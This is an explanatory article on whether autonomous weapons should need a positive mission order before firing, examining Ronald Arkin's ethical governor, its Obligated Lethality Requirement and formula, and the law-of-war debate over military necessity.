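# Military necessity as a condition for robotic lethal force

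## What does it mean for a robot to need a positive reason to fire?

An armed robot that selects its own targets needs rules about when it may shoot. These can be a list of prohibitions, such as bans on attacking civilians, soldiers who have surrendered, or anything outside a given area. Some designs also make the robot hold its fire unless a rule of its mission requires the attack, even when no prohibition applies. The main detailed example is the ethical governor, a software check on lethal action that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed between 2007 and 2009 at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin based this requirement on military necessity, the legal principle that ties force to a legitimate military purpose.

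Suppose a ground robot is guarding a bridge in a war between two states, with orders to destroy any boats or bridging equipment the enemy brings to the river. Its sensors detect a vehicle on a road some way off, and its software correctly classifies the vehicle as an enemy armored carrier. No civilians are nearby, the crew has not surrendered, and the robot's weapon is lawful to use, but no order covers carriers on that road.

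A licensing condition requires that at least one mission rule positively demand lethal force before the robot may use it. This condition changes the outcome only when the target is lawful and nobody has told the robot to attack it. A robot governed only by prohibitions may fire at that target, because no prohibition applies, but a robot with the licensing condition may not. Under either design, the robot may not fire if a prohibition applies, whatever its orders, and may fire if an order covers the target and no prohibition applies.

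### Forbidden, permitted, obligatory

The robot's prohibitions would come from the law of war and the rules of engagement (ROE). The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the international law on the conduct of armed conflict. ROE are a military authority's orders about when, where, how and against whom its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law, so a lawful attack on the carrier could still breach them. According to the US Army legal manual *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, ROE may put certain targets or weapons off limits for political reasons, such as world opinion or the risk of escalation.

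Under any such body of rules, an act is forbidden if the rules require people to refrain from it, obligatory if the rules require them to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. As long as the rules are consistent, everything obligatory is also permitted, but a great deal of what is permitted is not obligatory. Shooting at the carrier belongs in that last group. (Whether someone has expressly allowed an act, or has merely failed to forbid it, is a further distinction, and the case for Arkin's rule turns partly on it.)

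Obligations to attack do not normally come from ROE. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a model text that any country can adapt, separates ROE from tasking. ROE authorize and limit what forces may do, while operations orders and similar instruments assign missions. Even a complete and careful set of ROE would therefore not be enough to let a robot with a licensing condition fire. Someone would also have to translate the operations order into rules the machine could check.

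### Autonomous weapons and what forces have today

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat it as the standard view among governments and campaigners. They report that the United Nations expert group on the subject has agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, which adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think the UN definition is still too broad, because a weapon built only to hit objects may qualify as lethal if, for example, debris from a missile it intercepts kills people on the ground.

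Some governments have defined autonomy much more narrowly. In 2017 the British defense ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and said it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition seems made to serve a political aim. The ministry has since softened it.

On the US definition, the bridge robot is equally autonomous with or without a licensing condition. The common labels for human involvement don't show whether a weapon has such a condition either. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) distinguishes weapons with a human "in the loop", which need a person's action to work, from those with a human "on the loop", where a person can always intervene, and those with a human "out of the loop", which select and engage targets by themselves after activation. These labels describe what people do while the weapon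 is operating, whereas a licensing condition concerns rules that people wrote beforehand. An engineer could build one into any of these types of weapon.

Weapons that meet the US definition have existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood include anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar transmitters, along with missile interceptors and even landmines. *Warfare* lists sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx system for defending ships, and Israel's Iron Dome; a person may be able to control these, but cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine. Much of the new US guidance concerns drones. The US Army reissued its manual on countering them in May 2025 (Soldier Systems, *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*), and JIATF 401, a US counter-drone task force, has also issued a handbook. *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around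 Five First Principles*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that under the handbook AI sorts sensor data and flags anomalies but does not decide what to engage. Autonomy is subject to ROE, civilian risk and legal accountability, and is expected to have more latitude in contested combat than in homeland defense. Because this guidance covers only one kind of mission, it is weak evidence of how much autonomy other weapons have in use.

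Every weapon has some condition for firing, so "a positive reason" must mean something more specific. In the older examples, a mine needs pressure, and the sentry gun in *Warfare* needs a moving object inside its area. These conditions concern an event or the properties of a target. The bridge robot's classification of the carrier as an enemy vehicle takes far more computing, but it also concerns the target's properties. A licensing condition instead concerns whether the mission calls for this attack.

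### Two defaults in the rules for people

Long before anyone proposed putting the rules into software, armed forces had to decide whether an action is allowed when the rules don't mention it, and they have not all decided the same way.

The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* explains that, unless additional rules are in place, US commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, to accomplish their mission without first getting permission. If the competent US authorities have declared the carrier's force hostile, troops may attack the carrier because it belongs to that force, even if it has done nothing threatening. They must still spare anyone who is surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. A human crew guarding the bridge under these rules could fire on the carrier without an order that mentions it.

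Even so, the freedom to use force exists to serve the mission. An experienced commander at the bridge might let the carrier go by to keep the position hidden or to save ammunition for the boats, even though the ROE do not require that restraint. A machine that checks only prohibitions does not make this kind of judgment. A licensing condition is a crude substitute, since it adds a separate test of whether firing is linked to the mission.

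Cole and colleagues use the opposite default in an approach they call "restrictive." If the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority to take it, except in self-defense. If ROE drafted this way did not mention enemy vehicles, the crew at the bridge could not attack the carrier. This works much like a licensing condition, but Arkin's version is stricter. A Sanremo rule that allowed attacks on enemy vehicles would permit the human crew to fire, but the robot would still need a rule that required it to fire.

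The word "restrictive" can imply opposite defaults in rules of engagement (ROE). In American usage, a "restrictive" measure limits a commander who is otherwise free to act, so it makes sense only if whatever the rules don't mention is permitted. In the Sanremo handbook, a "restrictive" approach prohibits whatever the rules don't mention. A programmer given ROE marked "restrictive", with no further explanation, could not tell which default to build in.

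Neither system applies the same default to every activity. The US rules require specific permission from the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of a major command) for certain operations, tactics and weapons. The Sanremo handbook lets ships and aircraft exercise ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight without any specific rule. A force could, without inconsistency, set a stricter default for its robots than for its soldiers, or for lethal force than for movement.

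Superiors face the same choice in supervising subordinates. Under what the US Navy calls command by negation, a subordinate commander acts on his own initiative unless his superior stops him. Under positive command, he waits for approval. The Sanremo handbook provides for positive command through "retained" rules, which a unit can use only after a named level of command has approved their use. The approval may cover a single case, a period, an area or a mission. Officers request and grant it by the quickest suitable means and confirm it formally afterwards.

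### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air defense crews switch between the two defaults as the situation changes. They may have little time to tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one, and mistaking either for the other can be deadly, so commanders set a weapon control status in advance. *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), the previous edition of the Army's counter-drone manual, lists three statuses with the following effects.

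| Status | Drone that nobody has identified | Drone identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Crew may engage | Crew may engage |
| Weapons tight | Crew may not engage | Crew may engage |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defense or on a higher authority's order | Only in self-defense or on a higher authority's order |

"Weapons free" is a prohibition-only design, because the crew may engage any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" reverses the burden and requires a positive finding before the crew may fire, but only about the drone's identity. In the bridge case, a robot on "weapons tight" could still attack the carrier after identifying it as hostile. Only "weapons hold" would stop it. An order from higher authority under "weapons hold" is the closest the manual comes to a licensing condition, since the crew then fires because someone has told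 it to.

Commanders can set a different status for each type of weapon, volume of airspace or kind of aircraft, so a brigade may have one for drones and another for helicopters. The manual also keeps the status separate from the air defense warnings, a color code for how likely an attack is. Red means that an attack is imminent or under way, but the color does not itself determine what a crew may engage. The people in charge may change the warning without changing the status, or the status without changing the warning.

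The manual's wording would be hard to turn into code because it phrases "free" and "tight" as commands, beginning with the verb "engage", but introduces all three states as conditions under which weapons "are permitted to engage". Soldiers know that a crew on "weapons free" need not shoot at everything in the sky. If a program treated "engage" as an obligation, every drone not identified as friendly would meet its licensing condition under "weapons free", and the safeguard would have no effect.

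### Self-defense

Self-defense is an exception in all of these arrangements. The Sanremo rules permit it even under "weapons hold" or when the ROE do not address the situation, and the ROE for a mission generally do not limit it. Under the US rules, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units, including other US forces nearby, against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but they may limit individual self-defense by members of their units. Cole and colleagues note that for some countries unit self-defense is a right but not an obligation, and that some allow higher authority to restrict it.

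It is not obvious how much of this should apply to a robot. Suppose the carrier turns its gun on friendly infantry beside the bridge. A human crew could shoot at once, but a robot with a strict licensing condition could do so only if someone had written the defense of nearby troops into its mission rules. That rule would fit the American wording fairly naturally, since unit self-defense is already an obligation there. But the obligation rests on a commander, and someone would have to decide whether to extend it to a machine.

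Whether a robot may fire in self-defense depends largely on why soldiers may. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn (2016), then a US Army lawyer, disputes the common belief that soldiers have a natural right of self-preservation that overrides any order. He argues that soldiers on operations act in a public capacity, so the state decides whether they may use force, even in self-defense. Corn was writing about people. If the belief he disputes were true, a robot would still lack the right because it has no life to preserve. If Corn is right, the state could grant or withhold a robot's defensive authority, as it does a soldier's, and the designer would have to ask which it had done.

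A self-defense exception is also hard to keep narrow. The US rules define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force, where "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Corn gives an example from before the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, when US Marines learned that no forces had been declared hostile and that they could fire only in self-defense. Under the same rules of engagement, however, they were to treat anyone openly carrying arms in the area as showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary, and were allowed to attack. Corn argues that self-defense had in effect become authority to attack a class of people on sight. He accepts that the aim was to limit civilian casualties, and thinks that most such engagements in Iraq and Afghanistan were justifiable under the law of war on other grounds. But if a robot's licensing condition made an exception for self-defense,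 and its programmers had copied the Fallujah definition, the robot could fire on anyone it saw carrying a rifle, even if no mission rule required it to.

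## Does military necessity authorize force, limit it, or both?

Arkin's licensing condition rests on military necessity, so the law of war supports it only if that doctrine can rule out an attack that no specific rule forbids. One example is firing on the enemy carrier that the bridge robot has identified but has no order to attack. If military necessity only permits force, it does not prevent the robot from firing. If it limits force, someone may first have to explain what destroying this particular carrier would achieve. Lawyers have defended both positions, often from the same few texts. Some German commanders in the Second World War treated necessity as an excuse for breaking the law.

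### The Lieber Code and the St Petersburg Declaration

The modern concept owes much to the *Lieber Code*, the instructions that the US government issued to its armies in 1863, during the Civil War. Under Article 14, a measure falls under military necessity if it is both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and permitted by the law and usages of war. Article 16 rules out cruelty, torture to extract confessions, the use of poison, and any hostile act that makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult.

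The word "indispensable" in article 14 suggests a strict limit, but under article 15 necessity covers "all direct destruction of life or limb" of armed enemies, with no requirement that each death be indispensable. A lawyer can therefore accurately quote article 14 to show that necessity limits force, or article 15 to show that it authorizes force.

The code does contain a rule that resembles a licensing condition, but it concerns property. Article 44 forbids all destruction of property in the invaded country "not commanded by the authorized officer", on pain of death or another severe punishment. Article 15 does not require such an order before a soldier shoots an armed enemy.

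Five years later a group of states signed the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, usually known as the St Petersburg Declaration. It bans explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. According to its preamble, the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough to do that. The preamble concludes that weapons that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that object, and that using them would therefore be contrary to the laws of humanity.

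Later writers who see necessity as a restraint rely heavily on this preamble, but its limit concerns how soldiers disable the enemy. The aim of disabling "the greatest possible number of men" gives no reason to spare the carrier's crew. The governments also judged for themselves what necessity allowed and banned one type of projectile as a result, without asking soldiers to repeat that reasoning before each shot.

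### Kriegsraison and the Hostage Case

Kriegsraison is the claim that military necessity overrides the rules of war. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected it in February 1948 in the Hostage Case, the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals for crimes that included mass reprisal killings in Yugoslavia and Greece. The tribunal found that the defendants had treated necessity as a matter for them to decide and as a complete justification for their actions. It held that armies must follow the rules even if they lose a battle or the war as a result (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949). If List had too few troops to control the territory by lawful means, he could have limited his operations or withdrawn.

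The generals' attitude had a precedent in a German war manual. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948) shows the tribunal quoting the manual, which advised officers to study military history to guard against "excessive humanitarian notions".

The tribunal also said that necessity permits a belligerent, subject to the laws of war, to use "any amount and kind of force" to make the enemy submit completely with the least possible expenditure of time, life and money. How much that condition protects people depends on what the laws of war forbid, and in 1948 they forbade less than they do now. The tribunal accepted that an occupier could shoot hostages as a last resort, whereas the Geneva Conventions banned hostage-taking in 1949.

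Necessity did help one defendant. Lothar Rendulic had ordered the destruction of housing, roads, ports and communications across the Norwegian province of Finnmark as his army retreated from the Russians in 1944. He could plead necessity only because the rule he was accused of breaking, in the Hague Regulations of 1907, prohibits destroying enemy property except where the necessities of war urgently require it. The Russians did not pursue him as far as he expected, and the tribunal thought that in retrospect the evidence could well show the destruction had been unnecessary. It still acquitted him on this charge, because he could honestly have concluded from what he knew at the time that the destruction was urgently necessary.

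Kriegsraison is still occasionally considered. Finabel (2026), a cooperation body for European land forces, asked whether the doctrine had some merit, given that police forces commonly use the expanding bullets that the law bans in war. It argues that lawyers should consider changes in warfare when interpreting such bans, but does not accept that necessity takes precedence over the law.

The Hostage Case is strong authority that military necessity cannot override a rule. It doesn't settle whether necessity also limits attacks that no rule forbids, which is the question that matters for the carrier.

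### Military advantage in the definition of a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, includes military usefulness in its definition of a lawful target. Under article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The article applies to objects, while other rules determine which people a force may attack.

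An enemy armored carrier contributes to military action by its nature. In a war between two states, destroying it will usually also offer a definite advantage, because the enemy has one fewer vehicle to fight with. A warehouse that the enemy used last month and has since emptied would normally not qualify as a military objective.

Article 52(2) therefore requires a positive reason for an attack. That reason lies in the facts about the object and the fighting, and nobody has to have ordered the attack. The attack must offer an advantage, but it does not have to be indispensable, which was the Lieber Code's standard.

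### Three readings of the doctrine

On one reading, military necessity authorizes force. The US Army's 1956 field manual on land warfare defined it as the principle that justifies measures "not forbidden by international law" that are indispensable for making the enemy submit completely as soon as possible. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Geoffrey Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) quotes this definition and treats necessity as the basis of soldiers' authority to use deadly force. The paper also calls necessity a constraint, but mainly one that works through the rules on who is a lawful target. It cites the philosopher David Luban, who denies that the law's "licensing function" is as fundamental as its constraining one.

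Others hold that necessity is already built into the rules and adds no separate test. Reeves and Thurnher (2013), in *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?*, argue that states weighed necessity against humanity when they made the law of war, so soldiers who obey the resulting rules need no further analysis. Schmitt likewise treats necessity as part of the written law, and complains that people have invoked it both to excuse terrible abuses and to impose impractical restrictions on those who fight.

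In section IX of its 2009 guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that military necessity limits each use of force to what the situation requires. The treaties identify whom soldiers may attack, but apart from banning certain weapons and methods, they do not regulate how much force soldiers may use against those people. The ICRC fills that gap with the principles of necessity and humanity, which allow soldiers to use no more force than they actually need in the circumstances for a legitimate military purpose. In the ICRC's view, a person's loss of protection does not give soldiers a right to kill him without further consideration, but they do not have a duty to capture him in every case either.

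The ICRC supports this partly with the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899. Where no written rule covers people, the clause keeps them under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience. The ICRC concludes that conduct is not necessarily lawful just because no treaty expressly prohibits it. This is the closest the legal debate comes to Arkin's idea that the absence of a prohibition is not enough. But the clause does not make an attack's lawfulness depend on whether a commander ordered it.

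For the robot at the bridge, it makes no practical difference whether necessity grants permission or is already built into the rules. Either way, the carrier is a lawful target and no further test of necessity applies before the robot fires. Only the ICRC's reading adds a test at that point.

### Capture or kill

The disagreement has practical consequences when soldiers could take an enemy alive. The ICRC gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities and so has lost his protection from attack. But if the side under attack firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to arrest him without added risk to themselves or the people around him. Killing him would then use more force than they needed. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to an insurgent commander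 who goes unarmed to visit relatives in government territory, and to a crowd of civilians who block a bridge to protect retreating insurgents.

Israel's High Court of Justice took a similar position in a case on targeted killing. It held that forces may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use less harmful means. The court thought arrest was most practical in occupied territory, but accepted that it is sometimes impossible or too dangerous for the soldiers.

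The experts whom the ICRC consulted could not agree on section IX. Some held that soldiers may kill such a person only if they cannot capture him, while others insisted that the law of war contains no duty to capture. ICRC (2008), the report of one of their meetings, also covers whether the section stated existing law and whether its standards were practical. According to Reeves and Thurnher, many experts withdrew their support when the ICRC insisted on including the section, and the strongest opposition came from those representing the states most involved in military operations.

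The two groups were closer than this suggests. According to the ICRC, nobody claimed that soldiers must take extra risks to save an enemy's life, or that they could lawfully kill someone when there was manifestly no military need.

Corn and colleagues object that soldiers may attack an enemy fighter simply for belonging to the enemy force, until wounds, sickness, capture or surrender put him out of the fight. American soldiers learn to fire three-round bursts at the center of the body once they decide to attack, because a partly disabled enemy may still shoot back and hesitation endangers their own side. Corn and colleagues think a duty to look for gentler means would undo this training and replace a clear rule with one that is hard to apply under fire. They add that the Israeli ruling dealt only with civilians, whom soldiers attack for what they are doing rather than for belonging to an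 enemy force.

Corn and colleagues' argument from Additional Protocol I is more mixed. They call it the most humanitarian treaty in the law of war and point out that it contains no duty to use the least harmful means. Its proportionality rule protects civilians near a target but not the target himself. This is good evidence that states never agreed to a general duty to capture, but weaker evidence against the ICRC, which accepts that the treaties don't address the question and argues that general principles do. Corn and colleagues also illustrate the balance they favor with Napoleon's maxim that an injury permitted by the rules is excusable only so far as it is absolutely necessary, which on its face supports the ICRC.

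The law professor Ryan Goodman proposes a duty to capture that depends less on necessity. Soldiers may not attack anyone who is out of action, and Goodman cites the negotiations over Additional Protocol I to argue that this rule covers defenseless people in the soldiers' power. Reeves and Thurnher answer that the final text contains no such language and that the negotiating records show no consensus among states. If Goodman were right, a programmer could write his rule into a robot as another prohibition, but the rule would not support a licensing condition.

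The ICRC's limit could matter more often when robots are used. The ICRC does not expect troops to take additional risks to capture someone, but a robot that can wait, follow a person or block his path may expose no soldier to danger. The limit would still do little for the carrier's crew, because the ICRC expects necessity and humanity to add little to the specific rules in large battles between organized forces, and an armored vehicle in a war between two states is close to that case.

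### Necessary for what?

An attack can be necessary only as a means to some purpose. Dill and Shue argue in *Limiting the Killing in War* that military necessity restrains armies only if the law defines that purpose narrowly.

Dill and Shue start from a dispute in moral philosophy. Michael Walzer and Jeff McMahan both explain the rules of war in terms of the rights that individuals keep or lose. Walzer regards soldiers on the two sides as moral equals, while McMahan thinks their standing depends on their responsibility for an unjust threat. Dill and Shue believe neither approach can guide people in battle, because soldiers fight as members of a collective, many are mistaken or unsure about the justice of their cause, and the wounds they suffer have little to do with anything they have done. They argue that if the rules cannot separate justified from unjustified killing, the rules can at best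 limit all killing as far as possible without banning war.

Dill and Shue require an attack to be militarily necessary and also to comply with every other rule of international law. The law does not prohibit an attack that meets both requirements, but the attack may still be morally wrong. They take the purpose that an attack must serve from the preamble to the St Petersburg Declaration. On their account, an attack is necessary only if it contributes to a military victory by directly weakening the enemy's forces. Regime change and bargaining power do not count as purposes. Bombing civilians to break their morale is not necessary either, even if it would end the war sooner. Dill and Shue associate the argument that a quicker end justifies such bombing with article 29 of the *Lieber Code*, which defends vigorous warfare on the ground that "Sharp wars are brief." They think a law requiring soldiers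 to kill whoever's death would bring victory fastest would restrain nobody.

A state facing annihilation might object that it can save itself only by attacking civilians. Dill and Shue reply that belligerents routinely claim self-defense, so a loose exception would destroy the rule, and that other states should come to the victim's aid instead. This is a good reason not to write the exception into law, but it leaves a state whose allies don't help with no other way to survive.

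Dill and Shue treat necessity purely as a limit, but they apply it to whole classes of people. A side must engage enemy combatants to win a war, but it can win without attacking civilians. They want soldiers to have a simple rule, to engage only combatants, and they acknowledge that the law "cannot in general restrict the killing of combatants". How many combatants an army needs to kill, and which ones, is in their view an empirical question that calls for practical judgment. Under their account, the robot has no legal reason to spare the carrier, because its crew are combatants.

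### Can necessity oblige anyone to act?

The legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi gives military necessity a smaller role than any of these writers do. In *Military necessity* (2020), he argues that under the law of war it only permits measures and neither requires nor prohibits them. As far as this doctrine is concerned, a commander may choose whether to take a necessary measure.

Hayashi (2010), in *Contextualizing Military Necessity*, rejects both Kriegsraison and what he calls "counter-Kriegsräson", the theory that necessity cannot excuse a breach of an unqualified rule but can add restraints to it. The ICRC's section IX is close to that theory. For Hayashi, conduct is not unlawful simply because it serves no military need. On this view, a commander who storms an enemy trench that is of no use to his side may be a bad commander, but the attack is not illegal for that reason alone.

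*Requirements of Military Necessity in International Humanitarian Law and International Criminal Law* (Hayashi, 2010) treats necessity as having a legal function only as an exception that a particular rule provides for in advance. Rendulic's defense fits this exactly. Where a rule contains no such exception, a plea of necessity fails. Many lawyers explain this by saying that the rule already embodies a compromise between necessity and humanity, which is roughly what Reeves and Thurnher believe. In *Military Necessity as Normative Indifference*, Hayashi (2013) doubts that this is true of every rule, and his own explanation doesn't depend on such a compromise. If necessity only permits a measure, a commander can forgo it and obey the rule without breaching a conflicting duty.

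Even the ICRC's opponents did not claim that soldiers may kill where there is manifestly no need, which is a difficulty for Hayashi. He could answer that humanity, not necessity, rules out such killings, since he allows that humanity may sometimes demand something different from what a rule requires, but the killings would still be ruled out.

Hayashi's claim that necessity never obliges anyone matters more for Arkin, whose robot needs a mission rule requiring it to fire. If Hayashi is right, a programmer cannot derive such a rule from military necessity alone. The need to destroy a carrier may give a commander good reason to order it, but the duty to fire comes from the order.

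### The definition Arkin used

Arkin took his definition of military necessity from a US Army legal deskbook. In substance, it permits a force to target things that the law of war does not prohibit attacking, if attacking them will produce a military advantage. This requires a weaker link to the war effort than most older definitions do.

| Text | What the measure must do |
|---|---|
| Lieber Code, article 14 | Be indispensable to the ends of the war |
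| US Army field manual, 1956 | Be indispensable to the enemy's complete and early submission |
| British manual, 2004, which the ICRC quotes | Be required for the enemy's submission, at the least cost in life and resources |
| Additional Protocol I, article 52(2) | Offer a definite military advantage, against an object that contributes to military action |
| Arkin's deskbook | Produce a military advantage |

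The deskbook definition partly supports Arkin, because it requires an attack to offer some military advantage as well as to break no prohibition. But it still permits any attack that meets both conditions, and an attack on the carrier does. No rule protects the carrier, and destroying it would benefit the robot's side. Arkin's own definition therefore allows the attack that his licensing condition blocks.

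To justify the licensing condition from the law, Arkin needs something like the ICRC's reading, in which necessity separately limits each attack. Even that reading does not fully justify the condition, because an attack can be necessary without anyone having ordered it. Suppose the carrier is about to bring up troops who will overrun the bridge, and only destroying the carrier will stop them. The ICRC's limit would allow the robot to fire, but the licensing condition would not unless a mission rule covered the carrier.

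An order can also require an unnecessary attack. If an enemy boat drifts without power toward infantry who could safely capture its crew, the order to destroy boats still satisfies the licensing condition, although killing the crew might exceed the ICRC's limit.

Arkin therefore also has to assume that a mission rule can adequately replace a judgment of necessity. Whether a machine could make that judgment itself is a separate problem. The law of war does not prevent a state from adopting such a rule. Reeves and Thurnher deny any legal duty to capture, but accept that a state may impose one on its own forces as policy. A state could likewise require that its robots have a duty to fire before they may do so. It would have to justify that requirement on its merits as policy, because military necessity does not impose it.

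## How does the ethical governor make an obligation a condition of firing?

Arkin set out the licensing condition in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. His team at Georgia Tech then built a prototype of the governor and ran it on a simulated drone. The US Army Research Office funded the work. In his final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the law of war, its rules of engagement and other requirements.

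The governor sits between the weapons and the software that chooses the robot's actions, which Arkin calls the behavioral controller. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor allows or blocks it. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner trace the name to James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept the machine running within safe limits. Arkin's governor likewise only restrains the robot and does not start attacks. If the controller at the bridge never proposed firing on an enemy boat, the governor would have nothing to check, even though a mission rule required the robot to destroy boats.

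### From requirement to formula

Arkin calls the licensing condition the Obligated Lethality Requirement. It bans lethal force by default, and only a mission rule can lift the ban.

The governor's answer takes the form of a true-or-false variable, permission-to-fire, which must be true before the robot can use its weapons. It is true exactly when every forbidding constraint is upheld and at least one obligating constraint is true. Call the forbidding constraints f₁ to fₘ and the obligating constraints o₁ to oₙ, and count each as true when its conditions hold in the present situation. Then:

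permission-to-fire = not (f₁ or f₂ or … or fₘ) and (o₁ or o₂ or … or oₙ)

Applied to the bridge, this gives four cases.

| Does a prohibition apply? | Does an obligation apply? | Example | Prohibition-only robot | Arkin's robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Enemy boat under way | May fire | May fire |
| No | No | Enemy carrier on the road | May fire | May not fire |
| Yes | Yes | Enemy boat whose crew has surrendered | May not fire | May not fire |
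| Yes | No | Civilian car on the road | May not fire | May not fire |

The two designs differ only over the carrier.

The formula also means that Arkin's robot would hold its fire if nobody had loaded any rules. The first half of the formula would be true because no prohibition could apply, but the second half would be false because no obligation could be true. A robot that checked only prohibitions could shoot at anything in that situation.

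If a programmer leaves out an obligation, the robot won't fire even when its commander wants it to. Leaving out a prohibition is more dangerous, and the licensing condition only partly protects against it. For example, if nobody entered the rule protecting people who have surrendered, the robot would still spare the crew of a surrendered carrier, because no order covers carriers, but it could kill the crew of a surrendered boat.

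One true obligation is enough to meet this condition, even if the others are false, so a single broad obligation can undo the effect of several narrow ones. If someone added an obligation to attack all enemy vehicles, the robot could fire on the carrier, however carefully the order about boats was worded.

The formula has no exception for self-defense. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot does not need one, because it can and should value civilian lives above its own survival. They do not rule out a robot defending friendly soldiers under attack, but the formula would require an obligating constraint for that too.

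Arkin takes prohibitions from both the law of war and the rules of engagement (ROE), but takes obligations only from the ROE. His "ROE" must therefore include mission orders, which the Sanremo handbook keeps separate from ROE.

### How the governor stores its rules

Each constraint is a small record in a database. Arkin's team published a completed record for a prohibition on attacking cultural property. The second column below uses invented contents to show how the order about boats might look in the same format.

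| Field | Published prohibition | The order about boats |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Obligation |
| Origin | Laws of war | Rules of engagement |
| Activity | Active | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition | Destroy enemy boats at the bridge |
| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark | Target discriminated AND target is an enemy boat AND target is in the river sector |

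"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough confidence. The program evaluates only the logical form. A separate field holds a full description for people to read, so that the robot can explain to its operator why it fired or held back. Another field assigns the constraint to a class, such as proportionality or military necessity, but this affects only the order in which the program applies the constraints. The activity field lets planners keep a constraint in the database and switch it on for the missions that need it. The governor ignores inactive constraints.

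The records are split between long-term and short-term memory. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that apply on every mission, mainly those from the law of war, and changing them requires what Arkin's team calls "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the ROE for the current mission, including all the obligations. A robot with no mission ROE loaded would therefore have prohibitions but no obligations, and could not fire. Before deployment, an operator has to read and accept each obligation.

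### Turning sensor data into evidence

To evaluate a logical form, the program needs a truth value for each of its terms. One part of the governor takes in sensor data, the proposed attack, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence, and turns them into simple statements, such as "the target is inside a kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is close to a medical facility". It posts these statements to a shared store called the evidence blackboard. Another part matches them against the active constraints.

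The governor recomputes the evidence and re-evaluates the constraints in every cycle in which the controller proposes an action, so permission to fire does not carry over from one cycle to the next. If an enemy boat's crew puts up a white flag, a prohibition should apply in the next cycle, even though the obligation to destroy boats still holds. This protects the crew only if the sensors detect the flag before the robot releases its weapon.

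Arkin and colleagues contrast this timing with another arrangement for armed unmanned vehicles, in which someone locates the target beforehand and the vehicle receives clearance to fire when it arrives. In their design, people choose the target classes and areas in advance, but the robot must confirm the target during the mission. Permission-to-fire becomes true only when an obligating constraint requires the attack.

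All this depends on the robot recognizing what it sees. The perceptual system must attach a certainty to each classification, and planners set a minimum for each class before the mission. If the certainty for a possible target is below the minimum, the robot may not engage it, but can move to get a better view. Arkin's team did not build such a perceptual system. In their later overview, Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the technology of the time could not discriminate accurately enough in most situations, though they expected machines eventually to do better than people.

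A licensing condition offers little protection against mistaken identification. If the robot mistakes a fishing boat for an enemy boat, the order to destroy enemy boats will appear to apply, and the prohibition on attacking civilians will not. The condition helps only when no obligation covers the mistaken classification. For example, a robot that mistook a bus for an armored carrier would hold its fire if it had no orders to attack carriers.

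### The order of checks

The governor's algorithm runs through the following steps.

1. It continues only while the robot is authorized to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility.
2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It evaluates the prohibitions. If any applies, the robot does not fire. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports and replans.
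4. It evaluates the obligations. If none is true, the robot leaves the target alone and continues its mission.
5. It looks for a weapon and a firing position that would keep harm to civilians acceptably low. If it finds them, the robot attacks.

Arkin's team uses "satisfied" differently for the two sets of constraints. The prohibitions are satisfied when all of them are false, and the obligations are satisfied when at least one is true. If a programmer mistakenly used "all false" for both sets, the robot could fire at the carrier but not at the boats it had orders to destroy.

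The published wording can also mislead readers. Arkin and colleagues write that the prohibitions "or" the obligations must be satisfied before the robot fires, although their algorithm plainly requires both. A literal "or" would let the robot attack the carrier, because no prohibition applies, and also a surrendered boat, because an obligation applies. The code also has a confusing comment, which reads "permission given" once the prohibitions are satisfied, one step before the obligations are checked. At that point the attack is permissible under the law of war, but permission-to-fire is still false.

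The robot would reach the same decision if it checked obligations first, since both tests must pass. But because the program checks prohibitions first, it never evaluates the obligations when a prohibition stops an attack, so its report does not show whether an order covered the target.

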